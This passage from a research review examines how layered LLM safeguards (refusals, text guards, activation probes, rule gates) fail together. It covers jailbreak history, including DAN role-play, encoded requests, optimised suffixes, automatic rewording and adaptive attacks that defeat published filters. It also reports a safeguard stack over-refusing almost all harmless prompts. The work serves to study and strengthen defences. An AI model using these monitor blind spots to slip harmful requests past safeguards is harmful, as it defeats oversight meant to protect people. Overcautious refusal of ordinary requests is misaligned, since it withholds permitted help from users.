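The guard's correlations with the other safeguards were very low, between 0.014 and 0.110, but this reflects how rarely the guard failed and is little evidence that it failed on different behaviours. The formula limits how high a correlation can go when one defence fails rarely and the other fails often. The guard failed 3% of the time and the improbable-text filter 72%, so the maximum correlation between them is about 0.11. The observed correlation was 0.110, which means that nearly everything that got past the guard also got past the filter.

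Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites the prompt. It succeeded 19% of the time against the guard, despite trying only about a thirtieth as many prompts as the first attack, and 22% of the time against the undefended model. The guard had stopped the first attack almost entirely but made little difference to the success rate of the second. Each search adapted to the defence it faced, so these figures don't show what share of a fixed set of prompts the guard would have blocked.

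The difference between the attacks is consistent with the guard relying on explicit wording. The first attack surrounded the harmful request with other text but left the request unchanged, so a guard that relies on explicit wording could still detect it. The second attack, which got past the guard more often, changed the request into something the guard classified as harmless. Only the second resembles the softening in Karne's experiment.

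### When every safeguard sees the same prompt

To measure prompt overlap, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts that the first attack had produced against the seven safeguards and the undefended model, then gave all 800 to every safeguard. This test is much closer to Karne's because every defence receives the same text.

The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both results were the same as Vicuna's alone. Two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30 prompts. Without the undefended model for comparison, researchers could have mistaken these inactive safeguards for mechanisms with the same blind spot.

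The guard blocked 786 of the 800 prompts. Of the 14 it let through, about 11 obtained a harmful answer. Vicuna gave harmful answers to 73.5% of all 800, so about 10 of the 14 would be expected by chance. The guard's and the model's failures look independent on these prompts, but 14 prompts are far too few to rule out a correlation, and all of them came from an attack that did not disguise the request.

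The results were different on Llama-2-7b-chat, an equally small model that refuses much more readily. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, so the outcomes with and without the probe had a correlation of 0.965. This is the pattern Karne found in Gemma, here with prompts from an adaptive attack. The simple odd-token statistic blocked only 295 prompts but changed the outcomes much more, because many of those prompts would have succeeded.

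The rest of the comparison on Llama-2 is less informative. The attack succeeded on only about 15% of behaviours without safeguards, and the correlation between repeated runs varied from 0.171 to 0.504. That baseline is too unstable to show whether the correlation between two safeguards exceeds it. Difficulty explained only 34% of the association, compared with 71% on Vicuna, so its share varies between models. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method works best on weak defences and becomes uninformative when attacks rarely succeed. Today's leading models are much harder to attack than Llama-2 or Vicuna.

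### What the assembled stack let through

A provider might try to predict how a stack of safeguards will perform by attacking each safeguard alone and counting the behaviours on which all of them failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this prediction with the results of attacks on the assembled stack.

| Stack | Strongest safeguard alone | Prediction from separate tests | Attack success on the assembled stack |
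|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Vicuna, both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Vicuna, odd-token statistic and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Llama-2, all seven | 1% | under 1% | 0 of 300 |
| Llama-2, six without the guard | 5% | 1% | 6% |

Wherever the attack succeeded often enough for a useful comparison, the assembled stack let through more attacks than predicted. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. Six safeguards combined, without the guard, did somewhat better than the best of them alone on Vicuna, but not on Llama-2.

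Randomness in the attack explains at least part of the gap that Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between safeguards. The attack obtains somewhat different behaviours on each run, so counting only those obtained in every run lowers the total even without a defence. According to the formula, two runs against undefended Vicuna, each with 74% success and a correlation of 0.620 between them, would both succeed on about 67% of behaviours. The prediction for the two probes, which had almost no effect, is the same, so the gap for that pair is what we would expect from the attack's randomness.

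Interactions between safeguards are easier to see in the false alarms. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts on similar topics to the harmful ones. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of these prompts. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. On a second set of harmless prompts, chosen because they look harmful, the stack refused 398 of 400, which makes it unusable however few attacks get through.

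### Whether the two studies conflict

The finding that no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded the baseline is compatible with Karne's finding of a shared blind spot, because they measure different things. Karne measured prompt overlap, using the same text for the model and the monitor. The baseline result measures behaviour overlap, where the attacker writes a new prompt for each defence. It also compares one safeguard with another, while Karne compares the monitors with the model's refusals.

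Another difference is that Karne varied only the wording of each request, while Alotaibi and Ahmed used a fixed list of behaviours and let the attack choose the wording. Alotaibi and Ahmed's measure of difficulty therefore reflects how easily attacks elicit each behaviour from the model. If a common cause, such as reliance on explicit wording, affects some behaviours more than others, it will appear in their analysis as difficulty. Their result is compatible with a shared shortcut but isn't direct evidence for one.

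Where both studies measured prompt overlap, they agree about probes on models that refuse a lot. Their results for guards differ, possibly because the guards were tested differently. Llama Guard 3 missed most indirect requests in one study. The guard in the other study blocked 98% of attack prompts, but those prompts contained the original request, and the guard could also check the answers. That guard increased the share of harmless prompts on similar topics that went unanswered from 8% to 26%.

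### Rules and model judges

If shared training is part of the problem, a monitor that works in a completely different way should help more than another model. Yang tested this for AI agents, which can run commands and change files, using "gates" that check each action before the agent carries it out. One gate used 174 fixed rules to search the action's text for dangerous patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges.

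Yang tested the judges and the rules on 560 actions that a gate ought to block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with about 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. The rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of those judges missed the same 1.3%, or 7 actions, close to the 1.4% expected by chance.

To compare pairs with different failure rates, Yang converts each result into an effective number of layers:

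n = ln(joint failure) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate failure rates. Two independent layers give n = 2. The two judges were worth only 1.3 layers, and the rules with a judge were worth about 2.1. Using judges from different companies barely helped. A DeepSeek model paired with each of the other four judges gave between 1.3 and 1.4 layers.

This also measures prompt overlap without an adaptive attacker. It suggests that two language models make poor backups for each other even when different companies trained them, so a model-based guard may be a poor backup for a model's refusals. However, Yang did not establish that the rules and judges are independent. The tests for independence failed, mostly because there was too little data, and on a set of commands from another research team, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

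Rules are also a limited remedy. They missed 53% of one set of actions they were not written for, and a layer that misses half of all harmful actions adds little even if its failures are independent. Requests in ordinary language are probably even harder for fixed rules to catch, because a softened request may contain no dangerous pattern.

Yang added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions passed to a human reviewer as misses. But in any stack with three of the judges, the extra rules stopped nothing new, because the judges had already caught those actions. Firmer refusals could similarly make the model look safer in tests without reducing the number of leaks, if they stop only blunt requests that the monitor would have flagged anyway.

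### Combinations against fixed attacks

Defences whose failures are correlated can still work well together. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, and tested combinations of defences against five of the most effective attacks. An attack counted as successful on a behaviour if any of its attempts worked, with a limit of 5 to 80 attempts depending on the type of attack. The targets were Vicuna and GPT-3.5, both old and easy to attack.

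On average, Llama Guard reduced attack success by 67% when it checked the model's answers, and WildGuard reduced it by 71%. Together they reduced it by 84%. If their effects had multiplied, 33% × 29% of successes would have remained, a reduction of about 90%. Adding a third guard, GuardReasoner, which achieved 67% alone, raised the reduction only from 84% to 87%, whereas multiplying the effects would give about 97%. These comparisons are rough because the percentages are averages over five quite different attacks, but they still suggest diminishing returns from guards that do the same job.

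Combinations that covered different stages did better. The strongest recommended one had two guards on the prompt, a step that modifies the prompt, and three guards on the answer. It reduced attack success by 97%. In a test on two newer small models with mostly different harmful requests, the reduction was 100% for GPT-5.4-mini and 96% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The same combination wrongly rejected about 8% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, while the undefended models rejected none.

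Luo and Han measured how well whole stacks worked, but only against attacks that did not adapt to them. They chose attacks that worked well on models with no added defences, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular filter. Their results are good evidence that a stack stops published jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that it would stop someone who keeps changing a prompt to get past it.

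The comparison with independently written programs also fails here, because the theory assumes that inputs arrive in a fixed mix, whereas an attacker can choose them, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note. In the example at the start of this section, two independent layers both fail on 4% of harmful requests. Those layers protect well against people who send whatever wording comes to mind, but someone who learns to write requests within that 4% can get through every time.

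## What attackers did each time defences were strengthened

An attacker who can see that a defence has stopped an attempt may change the next one. If refusal defences push attackers towards requests that monitors also miss, the attacks that still work after refusals improve should be harder for monitors to catch. Jailbreaks have only about four years of history to check this against, while spam has a longer and better-documented history.

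### Spam filters and spammers

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between two players. The filter adds up how strongly each word in an email suggests spam, and blocks the email if the total is too high. The spammer can turn an email x into a different one, x′, at a cost W(x, x′), such as the number of words changed. If getting an email through is worth ΔU, the spammer looks for the cheapest x′ that the filter will pass, and makes the change only if

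W(x, x′) < ΔU.

The cost limit reflects the fact that a spammer gains nothing from an email so altered that it no longer sells the product.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated a contest between a spammer and a spam filter, using 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages, but it missed all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each. A filter that anticipated this strategy missed only 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the anticipating filter still missed 164. Synonyms were harder to counter because they remove the suspicious words, which stay in the message when the spammer only adds to it. Softer wording similarly removes the open statement of a harmful aim.

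When the simulated spammer and the filter both kept adjusting, they never reached a stable state. The filter learned to discount the added words, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then stopped discounting them, and they became useful again. The spammer knew exactly how the filter worked. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* calls that assumption unrealistic, but it also shows that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about a simple filter to evade it.

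Real spam changed less neatly. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of the SpamAssassin filter, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The new rules in each release matched spam less and less often after the release date, except for those in the last release, which was too recent to judge. They infer that spammers noticed the new rules and changed tactics. But developers write rules against whatever is common at the time, and a tactic at its peak will probably decline anyway. One trick, which used an email's formatting code to disguise words, began to decline at the end of 2003, months before SpamAssassin had a rule against it. Another, putting illegal characters in the subject line, became more common after SpamAssassin began to detect it. Many senders seem not to have adapted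 at all, since an older release was still the best detector for about 40% of the spam sent in 2010.

Once filters caught most spam, a small profit on a bottle of generic pills was no longer enough, according to *Spam*, a book excerpt in Scientific American. Spammers had to send far more messages and earn more from each one that got through.

These studies provide some evidence that attackers adapt to a defence that blocks them. They can't show whether adapting to one defence also defeats another, because they cover only the filter the spammers were trying to get past.

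### Role-play prompts

The jailbreaks that spread after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 often told the model to play a character who had no rules. The best known was DAN, short for "do anything now". These prompts had to get past ordinary refusal training. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions of DAN and found that later ones worked more often, with the newest succeeding in all 200 attempts. The paper attributes this to OpenAI having begun to block the older versions, but the same trend would appear if people had simply become better at writing such prompts.

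*Do Anything Now* (2023) gives firmer evidence because it tested the same prompts on different versions of a model. Prompts from online communities worked about equally well on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. On the November version, about 71% of the prompts from the larger communities succeeded less than 10% of the time. That version refused them even when the question they contained was what 1 + 1 equals, so it was reacting to the role-play text rather than the request. Three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time, possibly because OpenAI had not yet seen them.

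Role-play prompts were easy to monitor because they were long and people copied them from one another. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection of prompts from 2023 and then left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The prompts were written before this detector existed, so nobody had designed them to evade it. They had changed for other reasons, probably including ChatGPT's improving refusals. This is what we would expect if refusal defences push attackers towards requests that monitors also miss, but the effect was small, since the detector still caught more than nine in ten jailbreaks.

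The new prompts may have been different but no stealthier. When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on its own labels, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The data are also partly artificial. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 templates from a sharing website, chosen according to users' votes, and the researchers inserted nearly all the harmful questions themselves. Only the role-play text evolved in this collection, so the test could not detect people learning to soften the request itself.

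### Encoded requests and the limits of safety training

By spring 2023, people were also getting answers by putting requests into a simple code or a less common language. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains why this can work. A model acquires its abilities from a large and varied body of text, but its safety training uses a much narrower set of examples, so it can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. The paper calls this "mismatched generalization" and distinguishes it from "competing objectives", in which a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Role-play relies mainly on competing objectives.

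They tested 30 methods on three models, using 32 requests of the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to make their models refuse. The table gives the share of requests that got a relevant answer.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Encoded request | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of the methods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

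Claude refused every request written as a role-play prompt, even a harmless question, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it against that style. Six methods still worked on Claude more than a quarter of the time, and all of them encoded the request, split it up or buried it among other requests. On GPT-4, role-play remained among the most successful methods. The mix of successful attacks therefore differed between the two models, as the filtering version predicts. But encoding worked about equally well on both, so there is no sign that resistance to role-play had made Claude more vulnerable to encoding.

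Whether encoded requests are harder to monitor depends on the monitor. A filter can search for encoded text because it looks unusual, but a filter that cannot decode the text cannot recognise what is being requested. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. The weakness they describe arises because the model is more capable than the monitor, and it would exist however weak or strong the refusals were.

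The table also shows why the order of events is weak evidence of what caused them. GPT-3.5 rarely gave harmful answers to encoded requests because it usually failed to understand them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could decode them. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was also 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Refusals and abilities improved in the same release, so an observer would have seen stronger refusals followed by encoded attacks even if the refusals didn't cause the attacks.

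Encoding and fictional pretexts both still work on some models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven small open models, none of them recent. A judge model rated the answers as at least partly harmful for 62% of encoded or otherwise garbled requests, 53% of requests with a hypothetical or fictional frame, 14% of role-play requests and 8% of plain requests. One model, Mistral-7B, answered nearly half of the plain requests. Without it, the rates are 61% for encoding, 47% for hypothetical framing and 6% for role-play. Role-play, which developers have had the longest time to train against, is now only slightly more effective than asking outright, while hypothetical framing, which is much closer to ordinary speech, still succeeds about half the time.

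These rates probably overstate the harm. The judge rated only 7% of the answers to encoded requests as fully harmful, and a preliminary check by a non-expert human found much less harm than the judge did.

Attackers can make defence harder by combining techniques. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, the best combination succeeded 94% of the time, far more often than any of its techniques alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also combines techniques, choosing ones that a model already resists individually. A developer who trains against each known attack separately still has a very large number of combinations to cover.

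### Machine-optimised suffixes

Later in 2023, researchers published automated methods of searching for a suffix, a string of text that makes the model comply when added to the end of a request. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that one standard method makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find a 20-token suffix.

Nasr and colleagues trace the suffixes to researchers who hoped to repeat the success of similar algorithms against image classifiers. Developers had by then trained their models against many hand-written prompts, but that may not be why the suffixes appeared. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) points out that hand-written templates had required a lot of trial and error, which is another reason to automate the work.

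These suffixes were more conspicuous than the earlier role-play prompts. They usually look like gibberish, so a simple filter that blocks improbable text can catch them. Later search methods produced fluent text, which is harder for such a filter to detect. The gibberish already got past refusals, so the switch to fluent text was more likely a response to filters than to the model's refusals.

A monitor can miss even conspicuous attacks if it was trained to detect a different kind. Piet and colleagues' detector, trained on human-written prompts, missed some optimised suffixes. They caught these with a different test, which combines the suspicious part of a prompt with ten questions known to be harmful and checks whether a model answers them. This test works for a reusable suffix or template, but not for a request that someone has merely softened, because there is no separate part to test.

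### Automatic rewording and long conversations

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) tested the same group of attack methods every two weeks in early 2024 to see how their success changed when a model changed. After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in mid-February, every method became less successful except PAIR, the automatic rewording method. The results for GPT-4 were steadier.

PAIR is also one of the harder methods to detect, as the filter tests on GPT-4o showed. Chang and colleagues found that their system could recognise most attacks from stored descriptions of known strategies, but had to analyse the individual prompt more closely to recognise PAIR and a similar method, TAP. In this case, the update removed the easily recognised attacks and left one that monitors also struggle with. This result fits filtering well, although it comes from a single update to a single model.

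Chang and colleagues observe that recent jailbreaks rely increasingly on indirect meaning and on manipulating the model's reasoning, though many still share recognisable patterns, such as long stretches of harmless reasoning around the request. Their detector improved on the more changeable attacks as it added newly observed prompts to its records.

Attackers can also exploit long conversations, because developers and researchers had built many defences and tests around single messages. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) studies follow-up questions asked after a first jailbreak, some as ordinary as "tell me more". That message alone gives a monitor nothing to flag, so the monitor also needs to read the harmful answer that came before it. Such attacks are therefore hard to catch mainly when the monitor reads too little of the conversation. A provider can change how much the monitor reads without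 making it better at recognising disguised wording.

### Attacks aimed at the defence itself

By 2025, attackers of the best-defended models had to get past classifiers as well as refusals. Those who got past Anthropic's classifiers used paraphrases and disguised answers. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with automated attacks that they adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but most of the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

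Three of the twelve train the model on examples of attacks. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a published 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers failed against every harmful request in the test, and StruQ failed in every case. Three others change the prompt. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones, while RPO let through 98%. Two defences depend on a test hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel failed in every case. MELON let through 76% of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

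The remaining four are filters, so they are the most relevant to monitors. The table shows how they performed when placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the share of users' ordinary tasks that the system still completed.

| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks | Median tries before a success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
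| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the most attacks but almost halved the number of completed tasks. With the filters in place, attackers needed about two to four times as many attempts, which is a small obstacle for an automated search. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a filter, but adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time without a filter and between 49% and 81% with one.

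Nasr and colleagues tested these filters on prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a calendar entry, rather than on harmful requests from users. The planted instruction may be only to send an email to a certain address, which gives a filter no harmful content to recognise. The study tested only two of the twelve defences, Circuit Breakers and RPO, on harmful requests from users, and both strengthen the model's own refusals instead of monitoring it. The automated attacker also received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a provider would not normally show to users. The study is therefore good evidence that a low success rate for old attacks does little to predict the success rate of new ones, but only indirect evidence about monitors for harmful requests.

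Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant defeated each challenge, including all 29 setups that the automated search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of those setups, and the best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most single attempts failed. With the PromptGuard filter in place, between 1% and 24% of submissions worked, depending on the model. On five of the six models, that rate was higher with the filter than without it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much practice they had.

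### Whether the sequence reveals the cause

The results of Nasr and colleagues suggest a rival explanation for attacks that evade monitors, which is that attackers keep changing an attack until it gets past whatever is in the way. They would do this even if the model's refusals had never improved. For the three defences that change the prompt, Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defence and without it, so those defences did not select for anything new. One successful attack on RPO used a fictional pretext, a type of disguise that dates from the first months of ChatGPT.

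An attacker doesn't have to know about a monitor to adapt to it. The people in the competition did not know which challenges had a defence, and they beat the defended ones anyway. A blocked answer and a refusal can look much the same to a user, and either is a reason to try different wording. This makes it very hard to tell whether an attack was designed to evade a blocking monitor or does so as a by-product of getting past refusals. A monitor that only keeps records, without blocking anything, gives the attacker no such feedback. If its recall fell after refusals improved, adaptation to the monitor could not be the reason. Piet and colleagues' unchanged detector worked in roughly this way, and its recall fell only slightly.

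Published attacks are also a poor sample of attempted ones. A researcher who wants to publish a jailbreak usually needs a new method that beats current defences, so the literature would look like an escalating contest even if most attackers kept sending the same prompts. *Jailbreak Foundry* reports that test settings still vary substantially between papers, and that results depend on how researchers run the model and judge its answers. Success rates from papers of different years therefore don't form a reliable trend.

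Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for a contest between attackers and defences among ordinary users and did not find one. They collected 2.2 million conversations with chatbots and measured, among other things, how long, varied and predictable the users' messages were. Jailbreak attempts were barely more complex than normal conversations, even in communities that specialise in jailbreaking. In June 2023 the toxicity of the chatbot's replies fell, which Creo and colleagues attribute to a model update, but the complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same. If many refused users had switched to elaborate disguises, complexity should have risen.

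The study is much weaker evidence about softer wording. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt only if an automatic classifier rated the user's side as toxic. A politely worded request for something dangerous would usually count as a normal conversation, so the study would miss users who learned to soften their requests. Soft wording also needn't be complex, so the results are evidence against an escalation towards ever more elaborate prompts, but they don't show whether refused users turn to the plain, indirect requests that monitors miss most often. Creo and colleagues also warn that ordinary users could copy sophisticated methods from research papers, in which case publication would itself cause some of the escalation.

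*Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes a public game whose records follow the same people from one defence to the next. Players try to make a model reveal a password, and each level has a different defence. Since May 2023, more than a million players have submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses. These records can show how people change their wording after a defence stops them. But the players want a harmless password and expect a new defence at every level, whereas someone whose harmful request a chatbot has refused may give up.

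## Whether reading the model's activations catches disguised requests

A model has to interpret a disguised request well enough to answer it, so its activations might contain evidence of harm even when the wording gets past a text guard and the model complies. A probe that could find that evidence would catch many of the requests that refusals and text guards both miss. In Karne's experiment, the two probes and Latent Guard flagged fewer than a quarter of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. That result doesn't show whether the evidence was absent from Gemma's activations or the monitors failed to extract it.

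### Signs of harm in requests that models answer

Latent Guard comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compared a model's activations at two points in the prompt. The first is the last token of the user's request. The second is just before the reply, after a few fixed tokens that chat software adds to mark where the reply begins. The model has read the whole request at both points. For harmful requests that the model answered, the activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but the activations just before the reply resembled those for harmless requests that the model answers.

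Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the earlier signal represents harm. They gave the model harmless requests, asked after each one whether it could cause harm, and shifted the model's activations. Shifting them in the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests changed the model's answer from no to yes, while shifting them in the direction that produces refusals generally left the answer at no. This is good evidence that models can represent harm separately from refusal.

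Latent Guard turns the earlier signal into a monitor. Its developers average the activations for a set of harmful prompts (μ₊) and a set of harmless ones (μ₋) at each layer, or processing stage, of the model. A new prompt with activations h then gets the score

score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)],

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Latent Guard flags the prompt if the score is zero or higher. A linear probe instead uses a weighted sum of the activations, usually from one layer.

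On the model Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found a possible reason. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, in two Llama models. Successful jailbreaks suppressed some heads in early layers, but others in middle layers stayed active. A detector that reads these persistent signals and needs no training performed competitively on standard safety benchmarks.

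However, the suppression came from the words of the jailbreak template, and most of the attack methods Yin and colleagues name add text around a harmful request. A softened request has no template and may also lack the explicit statement of harm that keeps the other heads active. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about conspicuous jailbreaks than about the requests in Karne's experiment.

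### A judgement of the request or a plan to refuse it

A probe can detect harmful requests well without being an independent check on the model. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, describe a probe's score as a mixture:

score = a·J + b·P + noise.

The judgement, J, reflects features of the request that bear on harm, such as its topic and the action requested. The plan, P, reflects how likely the model is to refuse. Harmful requests usually produce high values of both, so we can't tell from a good detection score which one the probe is measuring.

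A monitor that reads only whether the model plans to refuse can catch disguised requests that the model nearly refused, but not those it is fully willing to answer. Suppose that a model has a 99% chance of refusing a blunt request, a 40% chance of refusing a softened version and a 1% chance of refusing a third version. The monitor can flag the second version, which the model would usually answer, because 40% is still far above the figure for ordinary requests. But the third version gets about the same score as a request for a recipe, so any threshold low enough to flag it would flag harmless requests too.

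Mishra and colleagues separated the two signals by using prompts on which models disagree. For any two models, A and B, they took only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They then measured how often A's score ranked a prompt that A had refused above one that A had answered, and did the same for B. Adding the two proportions and subtracting 1 gives

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1.

If the score depends only on the request, the prompts rank in the same order for A and B. B answered every prompt that A refused, so the better that ranking fits A's refusals, the worse it fits B's, and Π is 0. If each model's score perfectly follows its own refusals, Π is 1. In practice, even a direct measure of how likely a model is to begin its reply with a refusal reached a Π of only 0.45 to 0.49, partly because some refusal labels were wrong.

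They applied this test to 15 open models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2, with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared 38 activation readers, which combined different scoring methods and training sets with the two reading points that Zhao and colleagues used. They left two models out of the disagreement results because the refusal labels for those models were too unreliable.

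The original Latent Guard had a Π of 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Its scores therefore depended little on the individual model's decision at the first point and much more at the second, which supports Zhao and colleagues' distinction. But a low Π can't rule out a plan that all the models share, because such a plan would look the same as a shared judgement.

### What happened when the wording changed

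When the test prompts resembled the training prompts, every activation reader had a nearly perfect AUROC. Mishra and colleagues therefore built a harder set of 2,248 prompts whose wording suggests the wrong classification. Of these, 1,712 are harmful prompts disguised with slang, dialect, persuasive arguments, jailbreak wrappers and other methods. The other 536 are harmless but use similar wrappers or alarming words, as in a request for a plan to "assassinate" procrastination.

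The models refused a median of 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. To compare each monitor fairly with the model, the researchers set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as that model had refused. The table gives medians across the 15 models.

| What decides | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
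| Latent Guard, end of request | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-meaning classifier | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |

When it read activations at the end of the request, the original Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals in 13 of the 15 models and did not clearly beat them in any. It also had a lower AUROC in all 15 than the word-frequency classifier, which counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to unusual ones, and does not use the model's activations. The classifier was trained on 4,000 examples and the original Latent Guard on 200, but training Latent Guard on 4,000 raised its AUROC only to 0.65. At the threshold used in the comparison, however, the word-frequency classifier caught only slightly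 more harmful prompts than Latent Guard.

The linear probe in the table learned from the same 4,000 examples as the sentence-meaning classifier, which uses a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers. The two performed about equally well, so access to the larger model's activations added little overall. However, the probe ranked persuasively worded requests better than the classifier did in all 15 models, which suggests that the activations contain some evidence about these disguises. The probe needed a large training set to extract that evidence, and it still caught no more harmful prompts overall than refusals did.

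These results seem to conflict with Latent Guard's earlier success against persuasion, but the choice of threshold can explain much of the difference. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts, the probe flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful prompts that the models had answered. It also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, while the models themselves refused 4.5% of them. Tests with ordinary harmless prompts would have missed most of these false alarms.

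Jailbreak wrappers caused the same problem. When harmful and harmless requests came in similar wrappers, Latent Guard's miss rate on the harmful ones and its false-alarm rate on the harmless ones added up to between 78% and 96%, depending on the model. Guessing would give 100%. The total for Llama Guard 3, which reads only text, was 50%.

### Why reading later caught more

Moving Latent Guard to the point just before the reply raised the share of harmful prompts it caught to 44%. The typical gain over refusals within a single model was smaller, about seven percentage points, but it was clear in 12 of the 15 models. Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused and 18% of those it answered.

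The gain seems to come from measuring the model's decision whether to refuse more precisely than its reply allows. Latent Guard's original training prompts were harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so the average activations for the two groups differ in refusal as well as harm. Detectors that the researchers built specifically for refusal caught about as much as Latent Guard did.

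Mishra and colleagues tested this explanation by giving linear probes more examples labelled by harm. A probe that reads a judgement should improve with more training data. The probe applied just before the reply caught about eight percentage points more than refusals did when trained on 100 examples of each kind, but 2.5 points fewer when trained on 2,000. As it became less effective, it also became more independent of the model's decision, with its Π falling from 0.25 to 0.12.

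The same pattern held across all 38 readers. Those with a Π of 0.18 or lower beat refusals by at most three percentage points, and not consistently. Those with a Π of 0.25 or higher beat refusals by four to ten points. No reader had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25. The readers share many methods and training examples, so they are not 38 independent confirmations of the pattern.

This explains part of the shared blind spot differently from Karne. A monitor that reads the end of the request may miss softened requests because it relies on explicit wording. A monitor that reads just before the reply can miss them because the softened wording has already changed the decision that the monitor reads. That would also fit the Llama-2 result in the study of seven safeguards, where a probe mostly blocked prompts that would have failed anyway.

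The gain over refusals may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. When another language model checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. The model had therefore effectively refused some of the "answered" prompts that the monitor caught. Better labels would raise the refusals' score and make the weak results at the end of the request look even worse.

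For the same reason, the study is weaker evidence about leaks than about detection in general. In one case, a request presented as fraud prevention asked about fabricating invoices. Gemma-3-12B started to answer it, and neither Latent Guard nor Llama Guard 3 flagged it. But the study can't show how common such cases are, because not every answer was checked for harmful help.

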